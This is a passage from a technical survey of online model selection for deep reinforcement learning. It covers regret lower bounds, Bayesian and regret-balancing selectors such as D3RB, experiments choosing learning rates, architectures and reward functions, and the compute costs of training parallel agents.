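| Selector with C = 3 | 3√T | 33√T |
| Selector with C = 10 | 10√T | 10√T |

With C = 1, the selector matches the simple learner's rate but has ten times the complex learner's regret. With C = 10, it matches the complex learner's rate but has ten times the simple learner's regret. Values above 10 make both results worse, and no value gives both √T and 10√T.

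For a regret coefficient d, C = 1 gives d²√T and C = d gives d√T. The squared terms in the earlier bounds therefore do not come only from loose proofs. Corral's learning rate sets the same trade-off, as does d_min in D3RB. The D3RB bound, of order (d⋆²/d_min + d_min)√T, has the same form with d_min in place of C.

### How an environment can force the loss

Marinov and Zimmert's first proof uses an environment that reacts to the algorithm. It has one safe action and several risky ones, and it divides the run into phases:

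1. In each phase, the environment picks one risky action at random and makes it better than the other risky actions by Δ. The safe action is better than those others by 7Δ/8, so it is only slightly worse than the best one.
2. The phase ends when the algorithm has played risky actions about 1/Δ² times, which is just before it could reliably identify the best one. The environment then picks a new best action.
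3. After S changes, every action has a loss of 0 for the rest of the run.

The simple class contains the policy that always plays the safe action. The complex class contains the policies that switch actions up to S times, and its complexity is roughly S.

The algorithm loses about 1/Δ relative to the safe action in each phase it completes. With S = 100, C = 1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, it is allowed to lose 1,000 relative to the safe action. If Δ is 0.1, it loses about 10 per phase, so 100 phases would bring the loss to the full 1,000. Marinov and Zimmert choose the constants so that the algorithm probably has to stop exploring before the last phase ends. The current phase then continues, and the algorithm keeps losing an amount of order 0.1 per round relative to the best policy in the complex class, for a total of order 100,000, or 100√T.

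With C = 10, the algorithm's permitted loss is 10,000. The environment has to reduce Δ to 0.01 to bring the loss to this limit, so the final loss is of order 10,000, or 10√T. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm receives a signal whenever a new phase starts.

### Fixed environments and linear bandits

This environment is harsher than most, since a simulated control task doesn't change its rules in response to the agent. If the rewards are random and their distribution changes only at times that don't depend on the algorithm's actions, known algorithms achieve regret of order √(ST) without knowing S.

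Marinov and Zimmert also give a construction in which contexts and losses always come from one fixed distribution. One policy is safe, and at most one of many risky policies is better. Detecting that a better policy exists takes about as much data as finding it, so the same trade-off appears. But the proof covers only "proper" algorithms, which choose a policy without looking at the current context. For other algorithms, they prove a weaker result. For any fixed α with 1/2 ≤ α < 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order complexity^(1−α) × T^α for all classes at once.

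Zhu and Nowak prove a lower bound for linear bandits that needs no such restriction on the algorithm. The reward there depends on the first q features of each action, and q is unknown. An algorithm that knows q can achieve regret of order √(qT). If an algorithm's regret is at most B on all problems with at most half as many relevant features, and B is at least q, its worst-case regret with up to q features is at least

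qT/(1,024B)

Setting B = √T gives q√T, apart from the constant. This corresponds to C = 1 in the earlier table. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) achieves this rate without extra conditions on the problem. Liu and colleagues find a similar rule for the causal bandits discussed earlier. The product of the two worst-case regrets must be at least the number of actions times T.

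Zhu and Nowak also show that a version of Corral with ordinary rewards achieves the best possible trade-off for linear bandits, up to logarithmic factors. Their own algorithm outperformed it in experiments but does not improve on its worst-case rate.

These theorems don't directly cover SAC agents with different regularisers, whose policy classes need not be nested. A tight limit on the size of the weights allows a subset of the networks that a loose limit allows, but dropout and periodic resets have no such relationship. The lower bounds rule out a selector that works with arbitrary learners and always has regret of order d√T without knowing d. A selector designed for a particular set of agents could still have a better guarantee.

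The lower bounds are also weak for short runs. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, Lattimore's theorem, with its constants included, requires only that 8(B₁ + 2) × 8(B₂ + 2) be at least 1,000, which is true when both regrets are 2. In the earlier example with the same number of rounds, the upper bounds for D3RB and ED2RB exceeded 1,000. The theory therefore gives an engineer almost no information about where a selector's regret will fall between 2 and 1,000.

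### Learners that start slowly

The loss can be larger when learners need many plays before they improve. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) studies arms whose rewards rise as an algorithm plays them. It proves that any selector among algorithms for this problem can have linear regret relative to the best of them.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Over 10,000 rounds, learner A always earns 0.5. Learner B earns nothing on its first 2,500 plays, after which it earns either 1 per play or still nothing. The selector can't tell which until it has played B 2,500 times:

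- If it makes those plays and B never improves, it loses 1,250 relative to playing A throughout.
- If it stops earlier and B would have improved, it earns at most 5,000, whereas B alone would have earned 7,500.

Choosing at random between these two plans still gives an expected loss of at least 833 in one of the two cases. If B's slow start always lasts for a quarter of the run, the loss grows linearly with the run's length. Sharing data could reduce this loss, as in the earlier slow-starter example.

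### A Bayesian bound that is linear in d

In *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (February 2026) prove a bound that contains d instead of d². Their selector starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might face. It plays each learner once and then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the prior with all the actions and rewards so far, and samples one environment from the result.
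2. For each learner, it calculates how much regret the learner's past actions would have caused in the sampled environment.
3. It plays the learner with the smallest calculated regret. Only that learner receives the new reward, but the selector also uses it to update its beliefs about the environment.

Suppose there are two actions. Learner A has played action 1 six times and action 2 four times, while learner B has played action 2 five times. The choice depends on the sampled environment:

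| Sampled average rewards | A's calculated regret | B's calculated regret | Next learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: 0.7, action 2: 0.4 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | A |
| Action 1: 0.5, action 2: 0.6 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 0 | B |

As data accumulate, the samples become more alike and the calculated regrets approach the true ones. If each learner always plays its own fixed action, the method is Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian bandit algorithm.

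The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the prior is correct. Ignoring logarithms, the average regret over environments drawn from the prior is then at most of order

d × M√T + √(MT)

The best learner in each environment in the prior has a regret coefficient, and d is the largest of these coefficients.

Because of this definition of d, the Bayesian bound doesn't conflict with the lower bound. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance to problems of complexity 1 and a 1% chance to problems of complexity 100. Then d is 10, because the hardest problems determine it, and the Bayesian bound is of order 10√T for a fixed number of learners. Marinov and Zimmert's selector achieves 10√T on both kinds of problem with C = 10. The lower bound rules out achieving both √T on the easy problems and 10√T on the hard ones, but the Bayesian theorem doesn't guarantee that combination.

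Averaging also makes the Bayesian criterion easier to meet, because a selector can do well on average even if it does badly on rare hard problems. With C = 1, regret is of order √T on the easy problems and 100√T on the hard ones, but the average is 0.99 × √T + 0.01 × 100√T, or about 2√T.

Corral and D3RB also achieve Bayesian selection's linear rate when tuned to d. The Bayesian selector doesn't take d as an input, but someone who knew the prior could in principle calculate d. Afshar and colleagues describe the lower bound as d²√T, which is the case C = 1. They caution that average and worst-case bounds are not directly comparable, and leave a Bayesian lower bound as an open problem.

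One lemma in the proof needs a correction. It bounds the regret of the learner with the least regret by d√n, where n is that learner's number of plays, but the preceding result supports only d√t, where t is the total number of rounds. A weak learner with very few plays can have the least regret and still violate the first bound. Using √t instead adds only a logarithmic factor to the final result, so the rate is still linear in d.

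Specifying the correct prior is a much greater obstacle for deep reinforcement learning. An engineer would need a distribution over possible control tasks, a way to update it from experience, and the expected return of every past policy in each sampled task.

Afshar and colleagues also tested the selector with a wrong prior and with data sharing. Their base learners were four Thompson sampling algorithms on a two-armed bandit, and either three or all four had wrong priors. Sharing every action and reward among the learners reduced the selector's regret in all four combinations of right and wrong priors. When the selector's own prior was wrong, it recovered if one learner had the right prior, but performed poorly if none did.

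The theorem doesn't cover the version with sharing. The experiment also favours sharing, because a reward from a two-armed bandit is equally informative whichever learner chose the arm. Deep agents can learn much less from other agents' data than from their own, as the experiments on passive learning showed.

### Easier problems and lucky runs

The worst case requires differences that are large enough to matter but hard to detect. A selector can do better if bad learners are easy to recognise. The earlier regret balancing bound covers such a case, in which each misspecified learner loses at least a fixed amount, Δ, per round. For linear bandits, Marinov and Zimmert give the order of this bound as d√T + d⁴/Δ. If d is 10 and Δ is 0.1, the second term is 100,000, which d²√T reaches after a million rounds. If d is 2 and Δ is still 0.1, the second term is 160, which d²√T reaches after 1,600 rounds.

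The method in *Problem-Complexity Adaptive Model Selection for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2020) gradually identifies the relevant features, and its regret is similar to that of an algorithm given the problem's complexity in advance. Zhu and Nowak point out that its regret bound has an extra term, d²/γ^4.65, where d is the total number of features and γ is the size of the smallest non-zero coefficient. With 40 features and γ = 0.1, this term is about 71 million before constants, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely long runs.

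Luck can also reduce the loss from selection, because the bounds that Pacchiano and colleagues prove for D3RB and ED2RB depend on realised regret. If one copy of an unreliable learner has a coefficient of 2 instead of 10, the squared factor falls from 100 to 4.

### How the loss grows with the number of learners

The regret bounds for D3RB and the Bayesian selector both have a term proportional to M, the number of learners. Marinov and Zimmert's upper bound grows with √M, and Afshar and colleagues conjecture that theirs could be improved to the same rate. No selector for arbitrary learners can do better than √M. If each of M learners always plays a different arm, the selector faces an ordinary M-armed bandit, where Lattimore's theorem implies worst-case regret of order √(MT) relative to at least one arm.

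A logarithmic dependence on M is possible when data from one learner reveal how the others would perform. Kassraie, Emmenegger and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Model Selection in Linear Bandits*, achieve it for problems in which each learner uses different features and the reward is linear in at least one learner's features. Their algorithm, ALEXP, works as follows:

1. It usually plays an action suggested by a randomly drawn learner, but sometimes takes an exploratory action. The probability of exploring falls in proportion to 1/t^(1/4).
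2. It gives the action and reward to every learner.
3. It fits one regression to all the data, with a penalty that removes irrelevant groups of features, and uses it to predict the average reward of every learner's current policy.
4. It raises the probabilities of learners with high predicted rewards, whether or not they have acted.

The regret is of order √(T log³M) or T^(3/4)√(log M), whichever is larger. *Feature and Parameter Selection in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2021) also handles many models by converting the bandit problem into a full-information problem.

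ALEXP's bound grows more slowly with M but faster with T. Ignoring constants, T^(3/4) × √(log M) is smaller than √(MT) only while T is below (M/log M)². That threshold is about 21,000 rounds for 1,000 learners but only 10 rounds for five. ALEXP's guarantee is therefore useful for searching through many feature sets, but not for choosing among AVTD's five regularisers.

Like AVTD, ALEXP shares data among all its learners and scores the ones that haven't acted. However, ALEXP's scores are predictions of reward, and they are reliable because the reward is linear in known features and the exploratory actions cover all of those features. To benefit from sharing in the same way, AVTD would need to use the shared buffer to estimate every agent's return accurately.

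## Regret-based selectors in deep reinforcement learning experiments

The theory is uninformative for runs of a few hundred episodes, so the main evidence that selection by regret works in practice comes from experiments with deep agents. In most of these experiments, the selector chose among learning rates, network architectures or reward functions.

### Selecting a learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each gradient step moves a network's weights. In *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Afshar and Pacchiano (2024) tested six selectors on Humanoid: D3RB, ED2RB, Corral, regret balancing with coefficients supplied in advance, and the bandit algorithms UCB and EXP3. Each selector chose among ten agents with learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0000005. The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm. The selector picked one agent per episode, and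 only that agent learned from the episode.

D3RB and ED2RB obtained the most reward, averaged over three seeds. EXP3 and the older form of regret balancing kept using all ten agents, and Corral identified a good agent only near the end. UCB settled on a learning rate that was best early in training and kept using it after others had become better. Afshar and Pacchiano also trained each agent alone for about a tenth of the total episodes, and the agents with the highest returns were the ones D3RB had chosen most often.

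*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, by the same two researchers, repeated the comparison in December 2025 with five learning rates from 0.01 to 0.000001 on three MuJoCo tasks. D3RB and ED2RB again did best, while UCB led at first and then levelled off. The experiments used only three seeds, which is too few to separate selectors with similar curves, but UCB committed too early in both papers.

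The form of UCB in the 2024 pseudo-code may explain part of this. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the average reward of an agent with n plays, where δ is fixed. The usual bonus grows slowly with the total number of rounds, so UCB eventually returns to every option, but with a fixed δ it can permanently stop playing an agent. If δ is 0.1 and an agent's average is 0.2 below the favourite's, UCB stops playing it after about 115 plays, however long the run lasts. A selector that kept the regrets equal would give the same agent about 490 plays in 10,000 rounds and 990 in 40,000, if the favourite's regret coefficient were 1. An agent that improves late has a better chance under regret balancing, although it can still get too few plays, as the earlier slow-starter example showed.

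The 2024 paper also claims that a bad learning rate gets at most √N of N episodes. Its derivation gives a larger number, about d√N/Δ, where d is the best agent's regret coefficient and Δ is the bad agent's loss per episode. With d = 2 and Δ = 0.2, equal regrets would give the bad agent about 270 of 1,000 episodes, whereas √N is 32. The bad agent's share would fall to about 3% after 100,000 episodes, so regret balancing helps much more in long runs than in short ones.

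### Selecting a network architecture

The 2025 experiments also used D3RB to choose among three DQN agents on four Atari games. The first agent's network had only one convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in an image. The second had more layers but roughly as many parameters, and the third had as many layers as the second but fewer parameters. When each agent trained alone, the second did best and the third failed on almost every game. The table gives the share of rounds in which D3RB chose each agent.

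| Game | First agent | Second agent (best alone) | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Asterix | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The best agent received the largest share of rounds on every game, but it got more than half only on Pong. On Ms. Pac-Man, the first agent got almost as many rounds. Afshar and Pacchiano report that D3RB performed comparably to the best agent trained alone, again over three seeds. Its regret could still have been considerable, because regret accumulates over every episode and 42% of the episodes on Pong went to the two weaker agents.

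D3RB gives its agents equal turns until one fails the misspecification test. The Pong shares would result if all three agents played in a round robin for the first 63% of the run, and the two weaker ones then failed the test and had to wait while the best one played alone. In that case, the good final performance would have come from the last third of the run.

### How far an agent's share follows its regret

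Afshar and Pacchiano state a theorem that gives the shares exactly. If dᵢ is agent i's regret coefficient, its share of the rounds under D3RB is

(1/dᵢ²) / (sum of 1/dⱼ² over all agents j)

The proof doesn't support an equality. It starts from the fact that D3RB keeps all potentials within a factor of 3 of one another, which means that nᵢ ≤ 9(d̂ⱼ/d̂ᵢ)² × nⱼ, where n is the number of plays and d̂ is D3RB's coefficient estimate. The next line replaces both estimates with the true coefficients. This would require a lower bound on d̂ᵢ, because it is in the denominator, but D3RB's regret proof shows only that no estimate is more than twice the true coefficient. The proof then drops the factor of 9 and turns the inequality into an equality.

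The balance of the potentials does support the weaker statement that each share is within a factor of 9 of the formula's value when the formula uses D3RB's estimates. If the formula uses the true coefficients instead, the upper limit on the estimates only ensures that good agents are not played too rarely. If the best agent's coefficient never exceeds 2 and d_min is 1, no other agent can have more than 144 times as many plays as the best agent. A bad agent's share has no corresponding limit, because D3RB's estimate for that agent may be far too low.

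Suppose two agents always earn 0.5 and 0.8 per episode, and 0.8 is the most any policy can earn. With c = 1 in the noise margin, d_min = 1 and δ = 5%, the weaker agent first fails the test after about 360 plays, so in a run of 300 episodes D3RB would give each agent 150. The weaker agent's true coefficient would be 0.3 × √150 = 3.7 and the better one's would be 1. The formula therefore predicts that the weaker agent gets 7% of the episodes, when it would actually get 50%.

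The Atari shares can't be used to test the formula because Afshar and Pacchiano don't report the agents' regret coefficients. If the formula held, the failing agent's coefficient on Breakout would be only 24% higher than the best agent's. A simpler explanation of the shares is that D3RB took most of the run to tell the two agents apart.

### Selecting among identical agents

Afshar and Pacchiano show how a selector could make use of the differences between runs of identical agents. An agent succeeds if its regret after t plays stays within d√t throughout the run, and it fails with probability γ. If M copies fail independently, all of them fail with probability γ^M. To keep this below δ, the user needs

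M = ln δ / ln γ, rounded up

If γ is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, the ratio is 2.49, so three copies are enough. All three fail with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, whereas two would both fail with probability 9%.

The theorem concludes that D3RB achieves its regret bound with probability 1 − δ, but the proof counts only the agents' failures. D3RB's own guarantee can also fail, with a probability of up to 5% if it uses the same δ. The total failure probability is then at most 7.7%, so the regret bound is guaranteed with a probability of only 92.3%, rather than 95%. Running D3RB with a failure probability of 2% would lower the total to at most 4.7%.

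Each extra copy also raises the regret bound. For δ = 5% and d = 2, the table shows the number of copies and the factor M + d√M by which the selector's bound exceeds that of one successful agent, ignoring constants. The third row uses the rate at which Bu and colleagues' plain SAC agents diverged on Walker2d (17 in 32).

| Chance that one agent fails | Copies needed | Factor in the regret bound |
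|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 3 | 6.5 |
| 53% | 5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 29 | 39.8 |

The copies must also fail independently. A shared replay buffer could undermine this assumption, because one failing agent's data would enter every other agent's training.

The abstract lists selection among identical agents among the tasks with empirical support, but the deep reinforcement learning experiments test only selection among architectures and step sizes. The closest test is the earlier bandit task with ten copies of an unreliable learner.

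The copies in this theorem learn only from their own episodes. To estimate one copy's return from another's episode, importance sampling would multiply the return by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at every step. Over 1,000 steps, a typical ratio of 1.01 gives a weight of about 21,000 and a ratio of 0.99 gives 0.00004, so the estimate would be far too noisy for long episodes.

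### Selecting a reward function

*ORSO* applies D3RB to reward design. The true reward for a task is often too sparse to learn from, so engineers add terms that guide the agent, such as a bonus for staying upright. ORSO uses GPT-4 to write several candidate reward functions as code, discards any that fail to run, and starts a separate PPO agent for each remaining function. In each round, the selector picks one agent, trains it on its own reward function for a hundredth of a normal training run, and scores the resulting policy on the true task reward.

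The experiments covered six simulated tasks, including Ant, Humanoid and two robot hands. Each task used sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidate reward functions, budgets of 5, 10 and 15 times a normal training run, and three seeds. The baseline trained each candidate fully, one after another. At the largest budget, ORSO's task reward was 56% higher than the baseline's. On average, ORSO also matched or exceeded the performance of reward functions written by human experts.

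Much of this gain came from not training every candidate to the end. Two simple selectors also beat the baseline by a wide margin. One usually trained the current leader but picked at random 10% of the time, and the other tried all candidates briefly and then committed to one. D3RB was the best selector on average, closely followed by EXP3, which had done only moderately well with learning rates. ORSO is judged by the best policy found so far, so a round spent on a bad candidate uses up budget but doesn't directly lower the score, which may explain why EXP3 did better here.

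D3RB's advantage was clearer with large sets of reward functions. On Ant, the selectors had 1,500 rounds to choose among 48 or 96 functions, with five seeds. With 96 functions, that is fewer than 16 rounds each on average, and a full training run takes 100. D3RB consistently found a good function. The greedier selectors, including UCB, did not beat the human-designed reward on average, and EXP3 explored too much. To check D3RB's choices, the researchers trained agents separately on each of the 96 functions. D3RB's choices included the best function, which scored 10.24, and two others that scored 9.77 and 9.55. Many of the other functions scored below 5.

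The regret guarantee for D3RB assumes a fixed set of learners, so it doesn't cover the main experiments, in which ORSO replaced the candidate reward functions during the run. ORSO generated a new set and reset the agents whenever one candidate had completed a full training run or all of them were performing too badly. The test with 48 and 96 reward functions kept the set fixed, so it is closer to the theory.

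### Selecting a pretrained policy to improve

In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) studied agents that learn first from logged data and then from a limited number of new transitions. They trained 16 candidates per dataset, using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates each. The selector then had a million new transitions, divided into 200 rounds. In each round, it trained one candidate on 4,000 transitions and evaluated it on another 1,000.

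Instead of comparing average returns, the selector forecasts each candidate's progress:

1. It fits a straight line to the candidate's last few evaluations and extends it a few rounds ahead.
2. It calculates the uncertainty of this forecast, which is larger when the evaluations are erratic.
3. It picks the candidate whose forecast is the fewest units of uncertainty below the best return so far.

Suppose the best return so far is 80. Candidate A has a forecast of 70 with an uncertainty of 5, so it falls short of the best return by 2 times its uncertainty. Candidate B has a forecast of 50 with an uncertainty of 20, so it falls short by 1.5 times its uncertainty, and the selector picks B.

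The table shows results averaged over 23 datasets with four seeds. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to the best policy any candidate could have reached with the whole budget.

| Method | 1,000,000 transitions | 750,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained policy, no further training | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Train one random candidate | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Train all candidates equally | 63.1 | 60.8 |
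| Active selection | 82.3 | 76.6 |

Active selection did worst on Ant and Swimmer, scoring 53.6 and 64.6 with the full budget. Candidates on these tasks often went a long time without improving, so the selector could use up its budget looking for one that would. On three of the 23 datasets, active selection with the smaller budget did worse than training one random candidate.

The method was also sensitive to how many evaluations it used for the line. The main text gives a window setting of 3, but in a separate test, a setting of 3 lowered the average score by 5.6 points relative to the main results. The main experiments therefore probably used 4, the one setting missing from that test.

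Bozkurt and colleagues prove no upper bound on the selector's regret, but they derive a lower bound for an artificial case in which training has no lasting effect and every evaluation is an independent random draw. With 16 candidates and 200 rounds, this lower bound is negative, so it is uninformative.

### The regret bound at realistic budgets

Ignoring constants and logarithms, D3RB's bound is dM√T + d²√(MT). For d = 2, the table compares this bound with the largest possible loss. The third row shows what the bound would be if D3RB replaced the forecasting selector.

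| Setting | Learners | Rounds (largest possible loss) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 steps on DeepMind Control, as in AVTD's experiments | 5 | 300 | 328 |
| A million steps on DeepMind Control | 5 | 1,000 | 599 |
| Choosing among pretrained policies | 16 | 200 | 679 |
| ORSO's largest set | 96 | 1,500 | 8,954 |

With five learners, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 360 episodes, but takes about 36,000 to fall to a tenth of that loss.

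These figures are optimistic because the proof by Pacchiano and colleagues has leading constants of 6. With all the constants included, c = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound for 300 episodes is about 3,600, or 12 times the largest possible loss. The bound drops below the number of episodes only after about 44,000 episodes, or 44 million steps on DeepMind Control.

The guarantee therefore can't explain why D3RB worked in these experiments. In the test with 96 reward functions, D3RB found good candidates even though its bound was six times the largest possible loss. The support for using it at these budgets is empirical, mostly from three to five seeds per setting.

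### What is known about regularisers

A brief search found no experiment in which a selector with a regret guarantee chose among regularisers such as dropout, weight decay, layer normalisation or periodic resets, though one may exist.

The study by Bozkurt and colleagues comes closest in practice to online selection among regularisers. Two of its four algorithms differ in their regularisation, since CalQL learns deliberately low value estimates and ReBRAC penalises policies for departing from the logged behaviour. However, the algorithms also differ in other ways, and the selector has no regret guarantee.

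The closest theory concerns selection among model classes, which Lee and colleagues study for classes of different complexity. *Model Selection for Generic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that regret usually depends on the dimension and size of the true parameter vector, and that the guarantees can fail if the user underestimates either. Limiting the parameters' size resembles weight decay, but neither paper studies regularised deep networks.

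The results for learning rates may not carry over directly to regularisers. The candidate learning rates differed by factors of at least 10,000, so some were bound to perform badly, whereas several regularisers often perform about equally well. PPO agents also learn only from recent data, so they avoid the replay-buffer overfitting that makes regularisers important for SAC at high update ratios.

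Özalp's results for five levels of pessimism suggest roughly what D3RB could detect. Suppose five agents earned their final scores from the first episode, and D3RB used c = 1, d_min = 1 and δ = 5%. On Hopper, the scores ranged from 1,132 to 3,364. If the user divided all returns by 3,364, the worst agent would first fail the test after about 80 plays, or 400 episodes in total. A user who didn't know the best possible return might divide by 10,000 to be safe, and the worst agent would then first fail after about 750 plays. On Ant, the best two settings scored 7,083 and 6,907. Even with ideal scaling, D3RB would need about 64,000 plays of each to tell them apart, but choosing the wrong one would lower the return by only 2.5%.

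## The cost of parallel learners and the alternatives for the same computation

Selection either increases computation or reduces the data each agent learns from. AVTD trains all five agents at every step, which multiplies the computation. D3RB trains only the agent that acts, so each agent learns from a fraction of the data. An engineer could instead use the same resources for separate runs, a larger network or a better design for a single agent.

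### Costs of a run on Gym

On the Gym tasks, Li and colleagues used 300,000 environment steps, with 20 critic updates and one actor update per step. One agent therefore makes 6 million critic updates. Five agents make 100 per step, or 30 million in total.

The table compares four set-ups on HalfCheetah. Under D3RB, an agent is assumed to make 20 updates per step while it acts and none at other times. Network memory includes the slowly moving copies of the critics and the optimiser's running averages.

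| | One agent | Five separate runs | AVTD | D3RB with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 300,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Training transitions per agent | 300,000 | 300,000 | 273,000 | 60,000 on average |
| Critic updates in total | 6 million | 30 million | 30 million | 6 million |
| Consecutive updates if agents train side by side | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
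| Network memory | 3 MB | 16 MB | 16 MB | 16 MB |
| Replay memory | 50 MB | 250 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |

AVTD holds out about 27,000 of its 300,000 transitions. To train on 300,000, it would need about 330,000 steps, 10% more than a single agent needs. It actually makes closer to 27 million updates, because the agents don't learn during the first 5,000 random steps or, according to the pseudo-code, during held-out episodes.

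Memory hardly matters for networks of this size, but computing the held-out error can be a bigger problem. In the pseudo-code, AVTD computes it for every agent at every step, and by the end of the run the held-out set has about 27,000 transitions. An agent's 20 updates use only 5,120 transitions, in batches of 256, so scoring the whole set each time could take as much computation as training. Scoring a random batch, or scoring only once per episode, would avoid most of this computation.

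### Real robots and fast simulators

The robot that Haarnoja and colleagues taught to walk took about two hours to collect 160,000 transitions. At that rate, 300,000 would take about 3.75 hours. Simulators are far faster. In *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine*, Flajolet, Bizon Monroc and colleagues (2022) measured 0.65 to 1.21 milliseconds per step for SAC on six MuJoCo tasks, including the time the policy network takes to choose an action.

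Suppose that a simulator step and a critic update each take one millisecond, and that the computer makes all updates one after another:

| | Time on a robot | Time in a simulator | Time for critic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.75 hours | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Five separate runs | 18.75 hours | 25 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| AVTD | 3.75 hours | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| D3RB | 3.75 hours | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours |

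AVTD saves 15 hours of data collection on the robot compared with separate runs, but only 20 minutes out of almost nine hours in the simulator. Separate runs are the better choice in the simulator because each agent learns from its own data, and the engineer can see how each regulariser performs alone by comparing returns directly, without relying on TD error.

AVTD makes sense when data are hard to collect and the computer has spare capacity. But on a robot, the updates must also keep pace with the robot's steps. At 22 steps per second, five agents need about 2,200 critic updates per second, compared with about 440 for one agent. Unless the computer can update the agents in parallel, the robot will have to wait for the updates to finish.

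D3RB needs no extra updates, but it is poorly suited to a short run on a robot. With only 300 episodes, it may divide them almost equally, in which case the agent the engineer finally uses will have learned from about 60,000 transitions. It is better suited to runs with many thousands of episodes, to networks so large that updating all of them would take too much computation, and to on-policy agents such as PPO, which gain little from a shared buffer because they discard old data.

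### Many small agents on one accelerator

Five times as many updates can take less than five times as long. Most SAC agents use networks so small that training one agent leaves a modern accelerator, such as a GPU, mostly idle. Flajolet and colleagues used this spare capacity by stacking the agents' weight matrices, so that one operation updates the whole population. They also compiled the update step, which means translating it once into optimised code for the accelerator and reusing that code.

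On all but one of the accelerators tested, this was at least four times as fast as updating more than 15 agents one after another in ordinary PyTorch code. On the newest hardware, the speed-up with 80 agents was almost tenfold, so they took about as long as eight or nine would have taken in sequence. Giving each agent its own process on the same accelerator was slower on every device, and memory use grew in proportion to the number of agents.

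In one experiment, Flajolet and colleagues trained 80 agents on four T4 GPUs and 40 processor cores. At their 2022 cloud prices, the GPUs cost $1.36 per hour and the cores, which ran the simulations, cost $2.48. The total of $3.84 per hour is about ten times the price of one T4 and one core, but it covers 80 times as many agents. A single A100, a much faster GPU, would have taken the same time as the four T4s but cost $2.98 per hour instead of $1.36.

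Flajolet and colleagues conclude that a population can train in about the same time as a single agent, but their single agent used uncompiled PyTorch code. Compilation alone made updates two to 14 times as fast. Part of the apparent saving therefore comes from compilation, which would speed up a single agent too.

The saving also depends on small networks, and recent agents are larger. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of SAC for fast simulators. The agent collects data from 1,024 simulated environments at once and makes only two updates per 1,024 transitions. Over 10 million transitions, that is about 20,000 updates, whereas SAC at a UTD of 20 would make 200 million. Each update uses a batch of 2,048 transitions and networks of 2.5 million weights, enough to nearly saturate the GPU. Training five such agents on the same GPU would therefore take close to five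 times as long as training one.

FlashSAC cut training from hours to minutes for a humanoid robot that learns to walk in simulation before walking in reality. At that speed, an engineer could try several regularisers one after another in less time than a single run used to take.

### Population-based training

Parallel agents can also change their settings during training. In population-based training, agents with different settings learn independently for a while. The worst ones then copy the networks of better ones and continue training with new settings, so changing settings doesn't mean starting again.

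Flajolet and colleagues used this method for their 80 agents. After every 100,000 updates, they ranked the agents by their last ten returns and replaced the bottom 30% with copies of agents drawn at random from the top 30%. Each copy received new learning rates, a new discount factor and other new settings, none of which was a network regulariser. They compared the best agent in the population with the best of 80 ordinary runs that differed only in their seeds. After the same training time, the population's best agent was often better, sometimes equal and rarely slightly worse. Its final return did not always improve, which they attribute to default settings that earlier researchers had already refined.

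The method uses a lot of data. Each agent has its own environment and replay buffer, and makes about one update per step. The population therefore collects about 8 million transitions before the first replacement, which would take roughly 100 hours at the walking robot's rate.

Population-based training also quickly discards agents that learn slowly at first. It ranks agents by recent returns, as a greedy selector would, and permanently discards the networks of those in the bottom 30%, whereas D3RB would return to such agents later. Copying also works better for some regularisers than for others. A copy can continue with a different dropout rate or weight decay coefficient, but adding layer normalisation changes what the inherited weights compute. With only five agents, replacing the bottom 30% means replacing one or two, so the search would be very slow.

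### Combining regularisers instead of choosing one

AVTD's candidates included two combinations of regularisers, but a selector can only choose from the list it receives. Nauman and colleagues searched for good combinations directly in their study of overestimation, overfitting and plasticity. They took three methods from each of three groups and tested every combination with at most one method from each group:

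- **Critic regularisers** control pessimism. The options were the usual minimum of two critics, the bandit method TOP, and the pessimism weight of Cetin and Celiktutan.
- **Network regularisers** were layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and weight decay.
- **Plasticity regularisers** were full resets, a different activation function (CReLU) and an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss.

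Any group could also be left out, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues ran each design on 14 tasks, at both 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten seeds per setting, for a total of 17,920 training runs.

At 16 updates per step, full resets were the most robust single method across both benchmarks. Combined with layer normalisation, they gave excellent results on DeepMind Control whichever critic regulariser was used. Weight decay did little for plain SAC but worked well with resets, so a selector that tested the two separately would miss the benefit of combining them.

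Pessimism usually lowered performance once an agent had layer normalisation or resets. TOP, which adjusts pessimism online, was the exception among the critic regularisers and did well on DeepMind Control, but agents with no critic regulariser still tended to do better overall. This weakens the case for selecting a level of pessimism, at least in agents whose networks are already well regularised.

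Other results favour selection. Spectral normalisation was the best network regulariser on MetaWorld at 16 updates per step but ranked much lower at two. Taking the minimum of two critics helped on locomotion tasks in DeepMind Control but significantly hurt performance on MetaWorld.

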